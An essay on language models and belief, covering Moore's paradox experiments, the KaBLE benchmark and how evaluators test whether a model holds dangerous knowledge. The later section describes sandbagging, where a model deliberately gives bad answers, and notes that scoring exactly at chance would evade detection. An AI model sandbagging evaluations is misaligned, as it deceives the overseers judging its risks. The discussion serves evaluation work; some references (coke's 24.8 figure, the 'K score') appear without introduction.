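In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that nobody can sensibly say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did", although it might be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief. The sentence is no longer odd if the speaker is only reading it aloud.

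*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models recognise this, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 models with publicly available weights. The models judged sentences spoken by a fictional character called Robin, who made a statement such as "The side gate is closed" and then added "but I don't believe that" (Moore's kind of sentence), "but that's okay" (a harmless one) or "but it isn't" (an outright contradiction). Overall, the models accepted Moore's kind of sentence less often than the harmless one and more often than the contradiction. People rank such sentences in the same order.

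The judgments depended on more than familiar words. Paraphrasing the sentences generally didn't make the models more willing to accept them. But when Robin was reading the first part from a worksheet and adding a comment of her own, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that reasoned first and 40 for models that didn't, compared with 6 and 15 points for the harmless sentence.

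The researchers then checked whether the models were reasoning about what a speaker believes. They described 12 situations and asked how likely Robin was to say various things in each. Separately, they told the models what she had said and asked which situation she was probably in. The two sets of answers should match, but for most models they didn't.

In one example, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but does not believe it. Most of the models predicted that she would say it was not safe, and that she would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it". Yet when told that she had said this, the same models inferred that she had the evidence but did not believe it. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned before answering. The reasoning from Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues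 conclude that the models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences, rather than working it out from what assertion requires of a speaker.

The models were judging Robin's sentences, so the study is not evidence about whether their own outputs are assertions. A more direct test would look for Moore's pattern in the models' own statements. Suppose a chatbot states that Canberra is the capital of Australia and, when asked, says that it has no beliefs. The denial cannot be true if the first statement was a sincere assertion of the ordinary kind. But a developer may have trained the chatbot to give the denial, in which case the denial is weak evidence either way.

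### Other people's beliefs

The KaBLE benchmark (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation) mainly tests how models handle other people's claims to know or believe things. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, built it from 1,000 sentences, half true and half false. For example, one true sentence is that QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994, and its false counterpart changes the country to the UK. The researchers put each sentence into 13 templates, which makes 13,000 questions.

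A few templates do test the model's own information, with a question about whether the sentence is true. Others have the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The right answer is always yes, even when *p* is false. Still others concern what Mary or James believes, or whether James knows that Mary knows something.

Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports results for 24 models, published in November 2025. Models released since GPT-4o were right about 91% of the time when asked whether a sentence was true. But they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief if it was false than if it was true. For beliefs attributed to a third person, accuracy was only 1.6% lower when the belief was false.

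In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, one of the researchers, gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains. When he asks what fraction he believes they use, the model explains that the 10% figure is a myth. Because it has learned the relevant fact about brains, it corrects the user's belief instead of reporting it. A model that had learned nothing about the subject would have no correction to offer, and might do better on the question.

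How often models make this mistake depends on the wording. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, August 2026) reported tests of ten models with 18 expressions in place of "I believe". Accuracy was 50 points higher for true claims than for false ones with "I vaguely remember", and 28 points higher with "I believe". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. This reversal makes sense if models check the claim instead of answering the question, since a model that finds a claim false is likely to agree that the user doubts it.

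The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. On false claims, they were right 25.1% of the time when their reasoning checked the facts and 75.8% when it didn't. This comparison alone doesn't show that checking caused the errors, because some prompts might encourage both, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. For false claims introduced by "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain", accuracy was 48.3% with the ordinary prompt, 37.2% when the prompt required fact-checking, and 80.7% when the prompt forbade it.

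These models can therefore usually tell a user's belief from a fact, but they often answer a different question unless told not to. However, these results about wording and instructions come from only one of KaBLE's 13 tasks, and Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models such as ChatGPT.

### From no answer to no knowledge

The same kind of error can have serious consequences when developers test for dangerous knowledge. They may ask a model questions about biological or chemical weapons to find out whether it could help someone build one. A model may fail to answer because it lacks the information, because its training makes it refuse, or because a separate filter blocks the reply. It may also give bad answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

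Let *K* mean that the model has the information and *N* that it gives no useful answer. By Bayes' theorem,

P(*K* | *N*) = P(*N* | *K*) P(*K*) / [P(*N* | *K*) P(*K*) + P(*N* | not *K*) P(not *K*)].

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the information, and a model without it never gives a useful answer. If a model with the information would refuse 90% of the time, a refusal lowers the evaluator's estimate only to 0.45/0.95 ≈ 47%. Suppose the evaluator instead tests a version that was not trained to refuse and would fail only 5% of the time if it had the information. A failure then lowers the estimate from 50% to 0.025/0.525 ≈ 5%. The second failure is much stronger evidence that the model hasn't learned the information, even though the two outputs may be equally useless.

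Multiple-choice tests can sometimes detect sandbagging. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and will rarely get fewer than 15. If it gets only 5 right, it is probably avoiding the right answers, which requires information about them. A model that deliberately scores 25 would be harder to catch.

Tests of knowledge removal face a similar problem. Developers sometimes train a finished model to lose certain information, a process called unlearning, and then check that it fails questions on the subject. But the training may only have taught the model to refuse, or disrupted its answers only to questions worded like those used in training. Researchers have sometimes recovered knowledge that a model seemed to have lost.

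Researchers can test whether removed facts remain in a model by retraining it on half of them and testing it on the other half. This works best for facts that can't be inferred from each other, such as birthdays. If the model improves on the test half, the extra right answers probably come from information that was still in its weights. But retraining might also just teach it to answer questions in the right format, so researchers can retrain a comparison model on the same half, using one whose original training text never contained any of the facts. If the two models then do equally well on the test half, this is good evidence that the removal worked.

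### Evidence for each kind of claim

To support a claim that a model knows something, evaluators need to rule out other ways of getting the answer right. They can start by changing the question. Artificial Analysis's AA-Symmetry test checks whether a model's decision holds when its options are moved or reworded, or when the question is negated. For coke, evaluators could also ask about other fuels to see whether the model gives 24.8 for anything made from coal.

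The evaluator could then set a task that depends on the figure without asking for it, such as working out how much coke supplies 1,000 million Btu. The answer is 1,000/24.8, or about 40 short tons. Success would show that the model can use the figure as well as repeat it, which is better evidence of belief than a benchmark answer. The evidence is stronger if the model also declines to answer when asked about an obscure fuel for which it has no figure.

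A claim that a model does not know something is harder to support because it covers every way of asking. If the model never gives the right answer in *n* independent attempts, we can be about 95% confident that its chance of doing so on each attempt is below 3/*n*, or 1% after 300 failures. This limit applies only to the prompt the evaluator used. The model might do better in another language or with time to reason, and its hidden states might rank the right answer first, as the *K* score can show.

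For dangerous information, it is often enough to establish whether people with a certain amount of skill and money could extract it from the model, whether or not the model counts as knowing it. This is mainly what a developer needs to know before releasing a model. The test should cover whatever those people could do, including retraining the model if its weights will be public.

Evaluators should also show that their methods work. They could train a copy of the model to conceal a harmless fact, as Cywiński and colleagues did with the secret word, and try to extract it using the same prompts, probes and retraining. If the methods can't find this planted fact, their failure to find dangerous information in the original model is little reassurance.
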